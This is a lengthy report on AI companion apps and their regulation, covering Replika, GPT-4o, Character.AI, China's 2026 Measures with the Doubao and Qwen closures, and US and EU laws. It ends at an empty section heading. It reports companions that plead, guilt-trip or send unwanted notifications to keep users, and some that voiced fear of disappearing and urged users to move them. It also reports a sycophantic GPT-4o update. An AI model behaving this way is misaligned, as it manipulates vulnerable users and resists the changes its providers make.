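On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's maker, Luka, tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play worldwide without telling users. Companions that used to flirt now replied, "let's change the subject". Erotic role-play was a paid feature, and Luka had been selling lifetime subscriptions for $299.99.

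Roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with it. *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (Tong, 2023) profiled one of them, Travis Butterworth, a leatherworker who had spent three years with a companion called Lily Rose. On 24 March, Replika's maker, Luka, let people who had joined before 1 February go back to the old version.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 Reddit posts from before and after the removal. Positive posts rose from about 24 a day to 60, and negative posts from about 23 a day to 141. The total number of posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 (from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts), and the number that mentioned refunds rose from 3 to 321.

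The fivefold rise doesn't mean that five times as many users were unwell, because the baseline was only four posts and upset users had more reason than contented ones to go on Reddit. The content of the posts is better evidence of what users had lost. Of 100 posts that software classified as sad, in 40 the user linked the sadness directly to losing their Replika, as if the companion still on their phone were someone else.

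De Freitas and colleagues then asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update and rate from 0 to 100 how much they would mourn their old companion. In some versions the companion turned cold and rejected the user. Some versions also offered a way back to the old companion.

| | No way back | Way back offered |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8 | 16 |
| Companion turned cold | 51 | 39 |

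Offering a way back reduced mourning, but by only 12 of the 42 points that the cold update had added. When the companion had not changed, the offer made people mourn slightly more, perhaps because they wondered what the company had done.

Improvements can feel like losses too. In another experiment, 302 users imagined that a companion had become more capable. Better understanding of language raised mourning by about 8 points, while the ability to be in love with 600 other users at the same time raised it by 26. The users were only reacting to a paragraph of text, so the sizes of these effects mean little, but a company evidently can't assume that users will welcome an update just because its engineers consider it better.

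### GPT-4o in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI did not design GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, as a companion. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in relationships with general-purpose chatbots. None had set out to find a partner, and several had begun by using the chatbot for job applications or creative writing. These people had not consented to a companion in the way someone who installs Replika does.

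On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT with little warning. Many users protested, and some described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI responded by restoring the model for paying subscribers. About six months later, in February 2026, it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, with about two weeks' notice.

Lee and colleagues found that the mood in a Reddit community for people with AI partners was improving slightly before GPT-5 and worsened slightly afterwards. Some people said the change "lobotomized" or censored their companions. Others preferred the new model, and one was glad that hers was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* (2026) suggests that people grieve when an update changes so many familiar traits that they no longer recognise the companion as the same one. That would explain why one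 user might grieve over an update that another likes.

### Character.AI's restrictions, bankruptcy and sale

According to Do and colleagues, Character.AI said in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s before the end of November. The company was under legal and regulatory pressure after the suicide of a 14-year-old user. It first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, then stopped the chats entirely, which some found very distressing.

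A year later, on 12 October 2026, the company announced its bankruptcy. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of users who were minors, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Its users' conversations were now among the assets it could sell. The main objection came from 42 state attorneys general, who moved to block the sale of these chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million, subject to court approval. The company says in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that the service will keep running and that user data will move with it, except for the accounts and data of users under 18.

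*Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) puts Character.AI's audience at around 20 million people a month in February 2026. By that figure, the buyer bid about $1.60 per user for everything, including the software and the brand. Many users would probably pay more than that to keep their chats from a stranger, but they had no practical way to bid.

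An adult who objects to the sale of a companion service can delete her account, but this may not achieve much. Character.AI's terms give the company perpetual and irrevocable rights over what users write, even after they delete their accounts. A user accepts those terms when she knows who runs the service and has not yet confided in it. That hardly seems like informed consent to an unknown buyer holding several years of what she confided.

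### The power to revise a relationship

In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) says that a provider has this power when it can change how a companion behaves from outside the conversation, where the user can't hold it to account. A user whose companion turns cold can't ask the people who made that decision why, as she could ask a friend, because they aren't in the conversation. Parents who employ a nanny don't have this power over her, since they can set her hours or dismiss her but can't give her a new personality overnight.

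Lange argues that it is wrong to combine this power with a design that invites the trust people place in friends. Lange starts from the principle that anyone who deliberately leads others to rely on him takes on obligations to them. A financial adviser who has spent months winning a client's trust can't escape them by saying he never formally promised anything. Lange adds that creating expectations an arrangement cannot support is a further wrong. A companion's memory and constant attention lead the user to expect commitment, but nobody in the conversation has committed to anything.

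On this view, the provider wrongs users even if every change it makes is good for them, because it has invited a kind of trust that it remains free to disappoint. Users were glad when Luka restored the old Replikas, but this was another decision the company made for them. Lange accepts that other considerations can outweigh this wrong, and says it doesn't arise if the user runs the companion on her own computer and controls it herself.

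An obvious objection is that users know they are dealing with a company's product. Lange replies that providers deliberately design companions so that this knowledge won't guide how people engage with them, and that a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't undo the effect. This seems right about disclaimers, but the reply is less convincing if the companion itself tells Ruth every month that its maker may change it or shut it down, since she would then have little reason to expect it to last.

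She still couldn't hold the provider to account within the conversation, but it isn't clear why that should matter so much. She needs her complaint to be effective, wherever she makes it. Replika's users complained on Reddit and elsewhere and got a reversal in seven weeks. The better criticism is that Replika's maker, Luka, was free to ignore them.

Lange derives fairly modest duties. A provider shouldn't let a companion say "I'll always be here for you" unless it is willing to keep that promise. Policymakers should consider independent review of updates that affect established relationships, compulsory notice and limits on making money from intimate disclosures. A provider that can't guarantee continuity should either stop implying it or offer people their data, help with the transition and a period for opting out of a new personality.

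### Duties like a trustee's

A fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who has discretion over another person's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, August 2026) proposes that developers of AI assistants owe their users duties of this kind. A developer would take on these duties by building a system that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it. They could apply to a general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, as well as to an AI companion.

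| Duty | What the developer owes the user | Some of the proposed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Not to put its interest in engagement above her interests | Separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the system treats users; have outsiders review training |
| Care | To find out about harms she can't notice herself | Monitor large groups of users for gradual harm; have outsiders check any claim that monitoring is too expensive |
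| Candour | To tell her what she needs to know, at the start and whenever it changes | Give advance notice with reasons; let her export her history; allow time between announcement and change |
| Good faith | To change the system only for purposes she could reasonably expect | Record the reasons for major changes; involve established users where feasible |

A trustee who invests the trust's money in her own business breaches the duty of loyalty even if the investment does well, because her judgement was compromised. By the same reasoning, a developer that trains a companion to keep people subscribed breaches the duty even if no one is harmed. It must remove the conflict of interest or insulate its decisions from it, and if it can do neither, it must stop. Lange admits that insulation is hard, since engagement figures are closely tied to what companies train their systems to maximise. Applying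 this duty strictly might close much of the companion industry.

Suppose a developer decides that its assistant should challenge users more often, for their own good. It expects to lose money, and it announces the change and its reasons in advance. Lange thinks the developer may still be in breach of good faith, because people who signed up for the assistant did not agree to the developer's idea of how they should live. The developer would need an especially strong justification and should consider leaving users a choice.

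Legal scholars have objected to earlier proposals to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They doubt that anyone could enforce such duties across millions of users, and fear that the label would replace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the proposal to systems that people rely on over time, and by asking for changes inside companies rather than a new right to sue. This avoids some of the difficulty but leaves open who would make a company comply.

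### Fixing an unsafe product

Providers can reply that they must be able to fix a dangerous product quickly. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o so flattering that it validated harmful ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A compulsory month's notice would have delayed that withdrawal by a month. A duty to continue a service could also entrench dependence. The most attached users would have the strongest claim to keep their companions, and some of them are the people most harmed by keeping them. If a company learned that its companion was encouraging a teenager to harm himself, his attachment would be a reason to act faster.

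Lange accepts much of this. Neither proposal requires a company to keep a companion running forever. A company acting in good faith may make changes that the law requires, that prevent abuse, or that protect minors and other people, provided safety is the real reason and not a cover for a commercial one. Character.AI's ban on minors would probably meet this standard.

The difficult cases involve adults whom a companion may be slowly harming. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, the sycophantic chatbot made people slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but users chose it most often. Under the duty of care, a developer would have reason to correct the chatbot, but good faith would be a reason to hesitate, because users hadn't authorised the correction. Lange suggests that independent reviewers check the developer's judgement about which users can't see their own situation clearly. This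 is sensible, though the reviewers would face the same conflict between what users want and what seems good for them.

Companies can avoid much of the conflict by telling users when they change a product. Luka was under a regulator's order, but nothing in the order seems to have stopped it from telling users on the same day what it was removing and why. Companies can make urgent repairs immediately and explain them at the same time, while commercial decisions, such as retiring an old model to save money, can usually wait.

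A sudden restriction may not end dependence. The people Lee and colleagues interviewed worked around new safety limits. One used "glow" as a codeword for "love". Others moved their companions to different services, and some praised Grok for having fewer limits. The interviewees were committed members of companion communities, so the study probably missed people who gave up after a restriction. Still, a provider that cuts off its most attached users may just send them to a less careful competitor.

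### Notice, exports and deletion

Advance warning seems to help. In an experiment by Kim and others, cited by Do and colleagues, people who knew that an immersive AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than people for whom it ended suddenly, and the most attached people benefited most. Zhang and Xie (2026) interviewed 25 users for *The fragility of AI companionship* and found that uncertainty about what the platform might do itself strained users' relationships with their AI companions. They also call for notice of updates.

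Nobody knows how long the notice should be, or whether it is kinder to taper a companion off or to stop it on an announced date. Character.AI's two-hour limit was something like a taper, and some teenagers were still distressed, but without a comparison group that lost access overnight, it is unclear whether the taper helped. A long notice period could also be miserable for users if the companion's messages pleaded with them throughout. In Lee and colleagues' study, some companions produced messages expressing panic or a fear of disappearing when a model was about to change, and encouraging users to move them elsewhere.

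Users who did move their companions copied their saved memories and instructions into another company's chatbot. One woman said that her companion on Grok "still says all the same things", though a little less poetically. A man who moved his companion had to accept that it would be slightly different. An export therefore preserves some of the companion, and a user who has one needn't stay with a provider merely because it holds the only record of the relationship. For someone like Ruth, who wants to stop altogether, the only benefit is that keeping a copy of the conversations might make it easier to delete the app.

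Exports and an orderly shutdown cost money, and a failing company has little. Its managers also have to consider creditors, who regard stored intimate conversations as an asset. As with NeuroVista's brain implant, someone would have to set the money aside while the company was still solvent.

Deletion doesn't always end contact with an AI companion. Azam and colleagues studied 2,909 Reddit posts on privacy in romantic AI. One user had cleared a chat's history, switched off its automatic messages and archived it, but the bot still sent a notification on most days to try to start a conversation. "I just want old chats to go away forever," the user wrote. Another had asked a companion to stop storing memories about a traumatic experience, found its response unsympathetic and deleted the account. Posts like these can't show how common such problems are or whether a user has overlooked a setting,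 though a setting doesn't help someone who has looked for it and failed to find it.

Azam and colleagues recommend that platforms clearly distinguish between hiding a chat, archiving it, deleting it, switching off memory and preventing future contact. A company may already have used the conversations to train a model, and deleting them does not remove what the model learned. Stopping the companion's messages is much easier and, for Ruth, probably more urgent. She has never stayed away for more than four days, and a notification saying that her companion misses her could easily bring her back sooner.

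## China's right to exit AI companions and the closures that followed

Since 15 July 2026, companies that offer AI companions to the public in China have had to let users leave as soon as they ask. This duty comes from the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued on 10 April. On the day the Measures took effect, the operators of two of the country's largest chatbots shut down their companion characters, and many users lost access to characters they wanted to keep using.

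### What the Measures require

The Measures cover services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide ongoing emotional interaction. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they exempt customer service, work assistants, education and scientific research that don't involve such interaction. They probably don't apply to providers based abroad.

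Article 8 forbids providers to manipulate users emotionally into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. It also forbids them to cater to users excessively, induce dependence or addiction, and damage users' real relationships. It is unclear whether a provider must do all three to break this second rule. Latham & Watkins join them with "and", but an English version on a Chinese government website, Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026), has "or". If "and" is right, a provider could make a user with no close relationships dependent without breaking this rule.

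Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or induce addiction. An inspector could check for such a goal by examining what a company trains its model to maximise.

Article 14 bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for all minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Article 16 gives users the right to copy and delete their chats, and providers need separate consent to train a model on sensitive personal information from those chats. Article 18 requires providers to tell users that they are dealing with an AI, and to remind them with a pop-up if they show signs of dependence. Providers must also remind users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. Article 20 requires notice before a service ends, or a prompt announcement if advance notice is impossible,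 but sets no minimum notice period.

The fines are small. Where no other law sets a penalty, regulators start with a warning and an order to correct the violation. A company that refuses, or commits a serious violation, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). The maximum is 200,000 yuan, for violations that endanger life or health and cause harm. For a large company, the bigger risks are that regulators can order it to stop the service and that app stores must remove or otherwise act against apps that break the rules.

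### Changes from the December draft

The Cyberspace Administration of China (2025) had published a draft for comment in December. The final version is stricter about children and exit, but looser in several other ways.

| | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction | Ongoing emotional interaction, with listed exemptions |
| Exit without obstruction | "Emotional companionship" services only | All covered services |
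| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Virtual partners and relatives banned |
| User threatens suicide | A human takes over the conversation | Provider offers help and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Imitating an elderly user's relatives | Banned | No specific ban |
| Chat history | Right to delete | Right to copy and delete |
| Training on users' chats | Separate consent for all chats | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
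| Fines | None of its own | Up to 200,000 yuan |

Singer and Sheehan (2026) correctly identified the rule on training data as likely to be softened in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, because almost every company trains its models on users' conversations. The final version also dropped a ban on false promises that seriously affect users' behaviour. That ban might have covered a companion that promises never to leave even though its provider can shut it down at any time.

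### How far Article 19 reaches

Article 19 gives users the right to exit. Providers must offer a convenient way to leave, such as a button, a voice command or a keyword. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop the service promptly and must not obstruct the exit by continuing the interaction. If an ordinary goodbye counts as a request to leave, this bans the pleas and teasing hints that some companions use to keep people chatting.

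The right to exit seems to cover only the end of a session. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, renders the exit as "logging out". The article on exit does not require providers to close an account, cancel a subscription or stop sending notifications. Sending a message the next morning that says the companion misses its user would probably not break this article, though it might break Article 8.

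Ruth's app could comply with Article 19 for a year and she could still come back every evening, because the article stops the app from pleading with her to stay but doesn't address her grief or the friends she has lost.

The most concrete remedies for dependence are the reminders in Article 18. Ruth might never see the two-hour reminder, because she sends dozens of messages a day but may not chat for two hours without a break. The pop-up for users who show signs of dependence would tell her that her companion is an AI, which she already knows. The right to delete her chats is more useful, because she might have less reason to return to a companion with no record of the past year.

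### The July closures

Tencent closed the companion characters on its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. On 3 July, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would do the same on their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen, on 15 July. Many users had created these characters themselves. According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), Doubao had over eight million characters in May 2024, and its monthly users had since grown from 26 million to 382 million. Doubao let people view and save their old chats until 15 October, but Qwen's users lost access to theirs on the day of the closure.

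The Associated Press interviewed Li Linlin, 24, who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She never got to say goodbye and cried for days. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) quotes her as saying, "It was like we were forced to be separated by our parents." Other users uninstalled the apps in protest or urged people to call the authorities and the companies.

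Some people lost an AI copy of a dead relative. The Paper's *发送“爷爷”后收到红色感叹号* (2026) describes how Luo Mengmeng avoided talking to her AI grandfather the day before he was due to disappear. She scrolled through her phone instead, and compared herself to someone afraid of injections who looks around the room while waiting for one.

A woman surnamed Chen told Sixth Tone that she had based a Doubao character on her ex-boyfriend, using recordings of his voice. She and the character exchanged over 35,000 messages between November and the closure, about 140 a day. She describes this as an addiction that made her cling to the past. Yet when the closure came, she joined a group campaigning for users' rights, tried to move the character to another ByteDance app, and paid for a new version on another platform, but none of the replacements felt the same. She says she would be very willing to pay if Doubao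 brought the feature back.

Huxiu's *你的AI对象，要被强制“下线”了* (2026) reports that Doubao users had to back up their chats by hand, piece by piece. If a screenshot holds ten messages, Chen would have needed 3,500 screenshots to save the whole chat history. Doubao's notice also mentioned exporting text, but at least one user said this option was not available.

### What users wrote about the closures

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Companions Disappear*, studied how people responded on RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. They ran 55 searches for posts from 10 April to 10 August, used an AI model to pick out 1,556 that seemed relevant, and sampled 120 of these, stratified by date. By the time they collected the full discussions, 31 of the sampled posts had become inaccessible, including 14 of the 34 from after the closures. They analysed the remaining 89 posts, with 1,425 comments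 and 2,005 replies. Two researchers independently coded 30 of the discussions and agreed closely.

Many users tried to keep their companions in some form. Some kept the original account in case the company restored the character. Others copied the character's description and their old chats into another app, or rebuilt it with a model running on their own computer. One person who was advised to run a model this way didn't have a computer. A few users said goodbye and decided to rely on themselves.

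After the move, one user found that a companion could still talk naturally and refer to their past conversations. Another's companion began to mention events that had never happened, and a third user felt that she had lost her lover a second time. People judged whether a companion was the same one partly by what it remembered and partly by how it spoke and treated them, which depended on the model as well as the records. The right to copy chats therefore gives users a record of the relationship but doesn't guarantee that they can continue it.

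Users shared export tools and instructions but disagreed about tactics. Some called others traitors for moving to Maoxiang, the ByteDance app that Doubao recommended. Others wanted to punish ByteDance by giving Maoxiang bad reviews, but Maoxiang's users objected that this would endanger their own companions.

The study can't show how common any of these reactions was. People who were glad to be rid of a companion had less reason to post, and the search terms included "agent revival" and "opposition to AI-agent removal" but none aimed at people who felt relieved. The data also end less than four weeks after the closures, so they don't show whether people later felt better or worse.

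### What the law required and what the companies chose

The Measures don't ban companions for adults. Yuan and colleagues list Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao as companion apps that stayed open. Xingye asked for a guardian's details in its mode for minors, offered minors fewer characters and restricted their access between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The Measures didn't require Doubao to delete an adult's companion, or Qwen to cut off her chats on the day it closed. The companies also chose to give twelve days' notice, when they could have given much more because the Measures had been public since April.

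But the Measures did give companies reasons to close. A provider must carry out a safety assessment when it launches or adds human-like features, and when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. *AI情感陪伴新规施行在即，豆包、千问、元宝下架智能体服务* (Li, 2026) quotes someone in AI content safety who said the big companies had withdrawn their characters because they hadn't completed these assessments.

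Regulators also hadn't published detailed standards, which left companies unsure how to comply (Lv, 2026, *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features*). One open question was what counts as emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by the legal scholar Hong Yanqing that would require two of three conditions: the AI recognises the user's emotions, this recognition affects its replies, and it has a structured empathetic style. An ordinary assistant that notices a user is upset and answers more gently would already meet the first two.

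This was a particular problem for a general chatbot with millions of characters. Huxiu reports that users could coax even a character meant as a practical tool into emotional conversation, so closing them all was the easiest way to avoid the risk. Lawyers it cites thought that moving companions to a separate app was the safest arrangement under the new rules. ByteDance did roughly that, but the characters' memories didn't move with them.

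The companies may have had commercial motives too. Doubao's notice mentioned only a product adjustment. An industry observer cited in *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) suggests that the companies wanted to reduce their legal risk and to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects. Some RedNote users suspected that ByteDance wanted to make money from them by pushing them towards Maoxiang.

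The Measures probably made these characters risky, and closing them was a cheap way for the companies to respond. Three rivals are unlikely to have decided to close companions within the same fortnight by coincidence, although Yuan and colleagues rightly warn that the timing doesn't prove the Measures caused the closures. If the Measures did cause them, regulators share responsibility for the losses, because they could have published the standards before the deadline or given existing companions a longer transition.

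### Protecting exit and forcing it

The closures can be seen as protecting the people who lost companions or as overruling them. Xin Yanyan, a researcher at Fudan University, supports the protective view in Legal Affairs Reference's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026). She argues that a companion that constantly adapts to its user can gradually weaken the user's capacity for self-reflection, and that some companions use guilt to delay users who try to leave. *价值嵌入与程序防御* (Xin, 2026), an academic comparison based on the draft, says that American laws let adults decide what relationships they want with an AI and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm. The Chinese approach starts by assuming that users are vulnerable.

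On this reading, a user's wish to stay proves little. Chen's account supports this, since she calls her use an addiction and still wants it back. So does the British trial in which friendlier chatbots led some people to want the conversations more while enjoying them less. This is a good argument for banning manipulation and making exit easy, but a weaker one for removing a companion from someone who hasn't asked to leave. If dependence casts doubt on Chen's wish to stay, somebody should find a better way to ask her, as the Dutch patient's doctors did when they turned off the stimulation. A provider could have paused her character for a month and then let her choose. The closure gave her no such choice, and she soon paid for a replacement, so she had little time away from companions to reconsider.

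The opposite reading is that the closures overrode adults who knew what they wanted. One person on RedNote argued that people turn to AI when they can't get other emotional support, so taking it away leaves them with even less. Song Wenxin, 22, told the Associated Press that AI had helped her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and had no friends her own age there, a situation much like Ruth's first month. Like many Chinese users, she suspects that the government wants women to have more children and sees companions as competition, but this is speculation. A user in Kunming told Sixth Tone that she talked to her companion for more than five hours a day, and that it made her realise she was a worthy person. That benefit could be real even if the five hours were a sign of dependence.

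This reading also has a weakness, because a user who wants to keep her companion has no general right to make ByteDance run it, any more than a regular customer can make a café stay open. Her complaint is strongest if the state caused the closure, or if the company encouraged her to rely on the companion and then gave her 12 days to prepare.

The points from Ruth's case show what forcing everyone out can cost. With S again as the yearly value of staying, O as that of life outside and C as the exit cost, being forced to leave makes a person better off over T years only if

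(O − S) × T > C.

Suppose that some users are trapped, with S = 40, O = 50 and C = 20, and that others are content, with S = 60 and the same O and C. Over three years, each trapped user gains 30 − 20 = 10 points from a closure, and each contented user loses 30 + 20 = 50. If everyone's points count equally, the closure does more good than harm only if more than five in six users are trapped. If longer notice and a chance to say goodbye cut C to 5, the gain is 25 and the loss is 35, so the threshold falls to about 58%. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real proportions. But an exit right lets trapped users leave without taking anything from contented ones, provided the trapped users are able to use it.

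That last condition is the best argument for going further than Article 19. Some people can't leave even when nobody obstructs them, and a few may be grateful that somebody else ended it. They could ask in advance to be cut off, through a self-exclusion scheme that covers every provider, like the British one for gamblers. ByteDance closed Doubao's characters but directed users to its other companion app, which did little for anyone trying to stop.

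Contented users mostly asked for narrower rules. RedNote users suggested identity checks, time reminders, longer notice and read-only access to old chats, and some said they would accept reasonable charges. Identity checks would separate adults from children, which is all Article 14 requires, but they wouldn't distinguish Chen from the user in Kunming. Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable people too crudely and propose considering mental condition as well. This would fit the idea of capacity better than age alone, but somebody would have to examine people's most private conversations to decide whose wish to stay was sound. The provider shouldn't do this alone, and users would need a way to appeal the decision.

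## Cancellation rules and companion chatbot laws in the United States and Europe

China's exit article covers what happens when a user ends a conversation with a companion chatbot. American and European law on leaving a service began with a simpler right, to cancel a subscription.

### Six pages to cancel Amazon Prime

In June 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership scheme. According to FindLaw, the FTC alleged in its complaint that joining took two clicks. Cancelling took five pages on a computer or six on a phone, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement with FTC over 'deceptive' Prime program*. PBS's *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations* reports that customers had to confirm on three of the pages that they wanted to leave. Amazon internally called the process "Iliad", after Homer's poem about a long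 war. The FTC also alleged that executives had refused to simplify it because that would hurt profits.

The FTC based its case against Amazon on a general ban on unfair and deceptive business practices and on the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010. Under that act, a company that keeps charging customers until they cancel must disclose the terms, get express informed consent before the first charge and offer a simple way to stop. The act therefore protects both consent at the start and the right to withdraw, and the FTC accused Amazon of violating both. A week before the case settled, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken at least one part of the act, according to JURIST's *FTC settles Amazon Prime deceptive practices suit for $2.5B*.

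In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle an FTC lawsuit, including $1.5 billion for refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. It did not admit or deny wrongdoing. Regulatory Oversight's *Amazon Settles FTC Lawsuit Highlighting Regulatory Scrutiny of Subscription Practices* (2025) reports that customers who qualified would get $51 each, which is a little over three months' fees. Amazon must now let people cancel by the same method they used to join, without difficulty, cost or delay. It also had to drop a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", an example of the confirmshaming that designers have complained about for years.

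A few minutes of clicking was enough to keep many people paying for Prime, though they didn't want it and none of them was attached to it the way Ruth is to her companion. The 35 million include people who never realised they had joined, so fewer than that tried to leave and gave up.

### Cancelling with one click

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a rule that would have required every business to make cancelling a subscription as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck down this "click-to-cancel" rule in July 2025, days before it was due to take effect, according to NutraIngredients' *FTC's Click-to-Cancel Rule blocked by court* (2025). The judges objected to the FTC's procedure because it had not published the preliminary analysis of costs and alternatives required for a rule that will affect the economy by more than $100 million. They said they did not endorse unfair subscription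 practices, so the decision is not an argument against easy cancellation.

The FTC restarted its rulemaking in March 2026 by asking for comments on a possible new rule, as Gibson Dunn's *FTC Restarts Negative Option Rulemaking After Eighth Circuit Vacatur* (2026) reports. Mondaq's *I'm Not Dead Yet* calls this the beginning of a years-long process. Until it ends, the FTC can sue companies one at a time under the 2010 act. Some places have adopted their own rules in the meantime, including New York City, whose click-to-cancel rule took effect on 1 October 2026, according to TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026).

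Since 19 June 2026, a European Union directive adopted in 2023 has required businesses that sell to consumers online to provide a withdrawal button, labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear. The customer identifies her contract and presses a second button to confirm, without having to give a reason, and the business must acknowledge the withdrawal. But the right to withdraw normally lasts only 14 days, so it resembles the three-day right to cancel that American law gives people who buy from a door-to-door salesman. Ruth was happy with her app for the first 14 days, so she would have had no reason to use the button in time. After the 14 days, how a customer can end a subscription depends mainly on her contract and on national law.

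Even a perfect cancel button would do little for Ruth. In the example where leaving is painful, staying is worth 40 points a year to her and life outside is worth 50, but the difficulty of leaving subtracts 20. Suppose 2 of those 20 points are the nuisance of cancelling and 18 are grief. Removing the nuisance raises the value of leaving from 30 to 32, which is still less than 40, so she stays. The button would lead her to leave only if the nuisance made up more than half of the 20 points. For a Prime customer, the nuisance of cancelling was probably nearly all of the difficulty of leaving.

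### Twelve state laws on companions

By September 2026, twelve American states had passed laws on companion chatbots. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares them. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force. The laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington take effect in 2027.

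All twelve laws require providers to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Ten of them add protections for minors, typically against sexual content, manipulation and tricks that prolong use. In most of those ten, the protections apply only if the provider knows, or has reason to know, that a user is under 18. Connecticut's law is unusual because it forbids offering minors a companion chatbot at all if the provider can foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful conversations.

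Washington and Oregon restrict how companion chatbots may respond when a user tries to leave or cut back. The Washington State Legislature's bill requires reasonable measures against "simulating feelings of emotional distress, loneliness, guilt, or abandonment" when a user wants to end a conversation, use the chatbot less, or delete their account. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* lists the same tactics in its summary of the final law. The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* covers the same three situations and prohibits a companion from responding with a message that "simulates emotional distress", according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026).

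These clauses are better drafted than China's in one respect, because they expressly cover a user deleting her account as well as one logging off for the night. But they protect only minors. They also may not cover the tactic that kept people longest in the Harvard experiments, a hint that the companion had one more thing to say, because it involves no show of distress. Washington's list of forbidden techniques gives only examples, so a court there could still count the hint as manipulation.

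### California's two laws

California's SB 243 has applied since January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. The text of the law, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires a provider to tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human. Ruth deliberately installed an AI companion, so she probably isn't entitled to that notice. Her provider must have a protocol for suicidal users and warn that companions may not suit some minors. The law doesn't prohibit her companion from begging her to stay.

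The provider has additional duties to users it knows are minors. It must tell them they are talking to an AI, remind them every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to keep the companion from showing them sexually explicit images or urging them to have sex. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

An earlier version of the bill would have done more for adults. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it would have required providers to take reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging greater use or giving rewards at unpredictable intervals. Every user would have received the three-hourly reminder. The final law also requires providers to report each year, from July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. It does not require them to report how many users deleted the app and reinstalled it within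 a week, though the legislature could easily have added this to the same report.

On 10 September 2026 the governor signed a second law, SB 1119, known as "Adam's Law" after a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. His parents have sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him. Providers must either determine each user's age or give everyone the main protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). A user's own claim to be an adult probably won't be enough.

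Under the signed text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), a minor's companion chatbot will by default have no lasting memory and send no push notifications. It will stop after an hour of continuous use or two hours in a day, and only a parent can change these settings. Providers must also take reasonable measures to keep the chatbot from claiming to have emotions, asking for purchases to keep the relationship going, encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support, or "discouraging the child from taking breaks or suggesting the child needs to return frequently".

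The two-hour limit covers only companions from one provider, so a teenager can move to another provider's app. Adam's Law also deletes SB 243's protections for known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of the new protections don't start until 1 July. Unless another provision covers those six months, Californian children will apparently have less protection in spring 2027 than they have now.

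### New York's ban on simulated friendship

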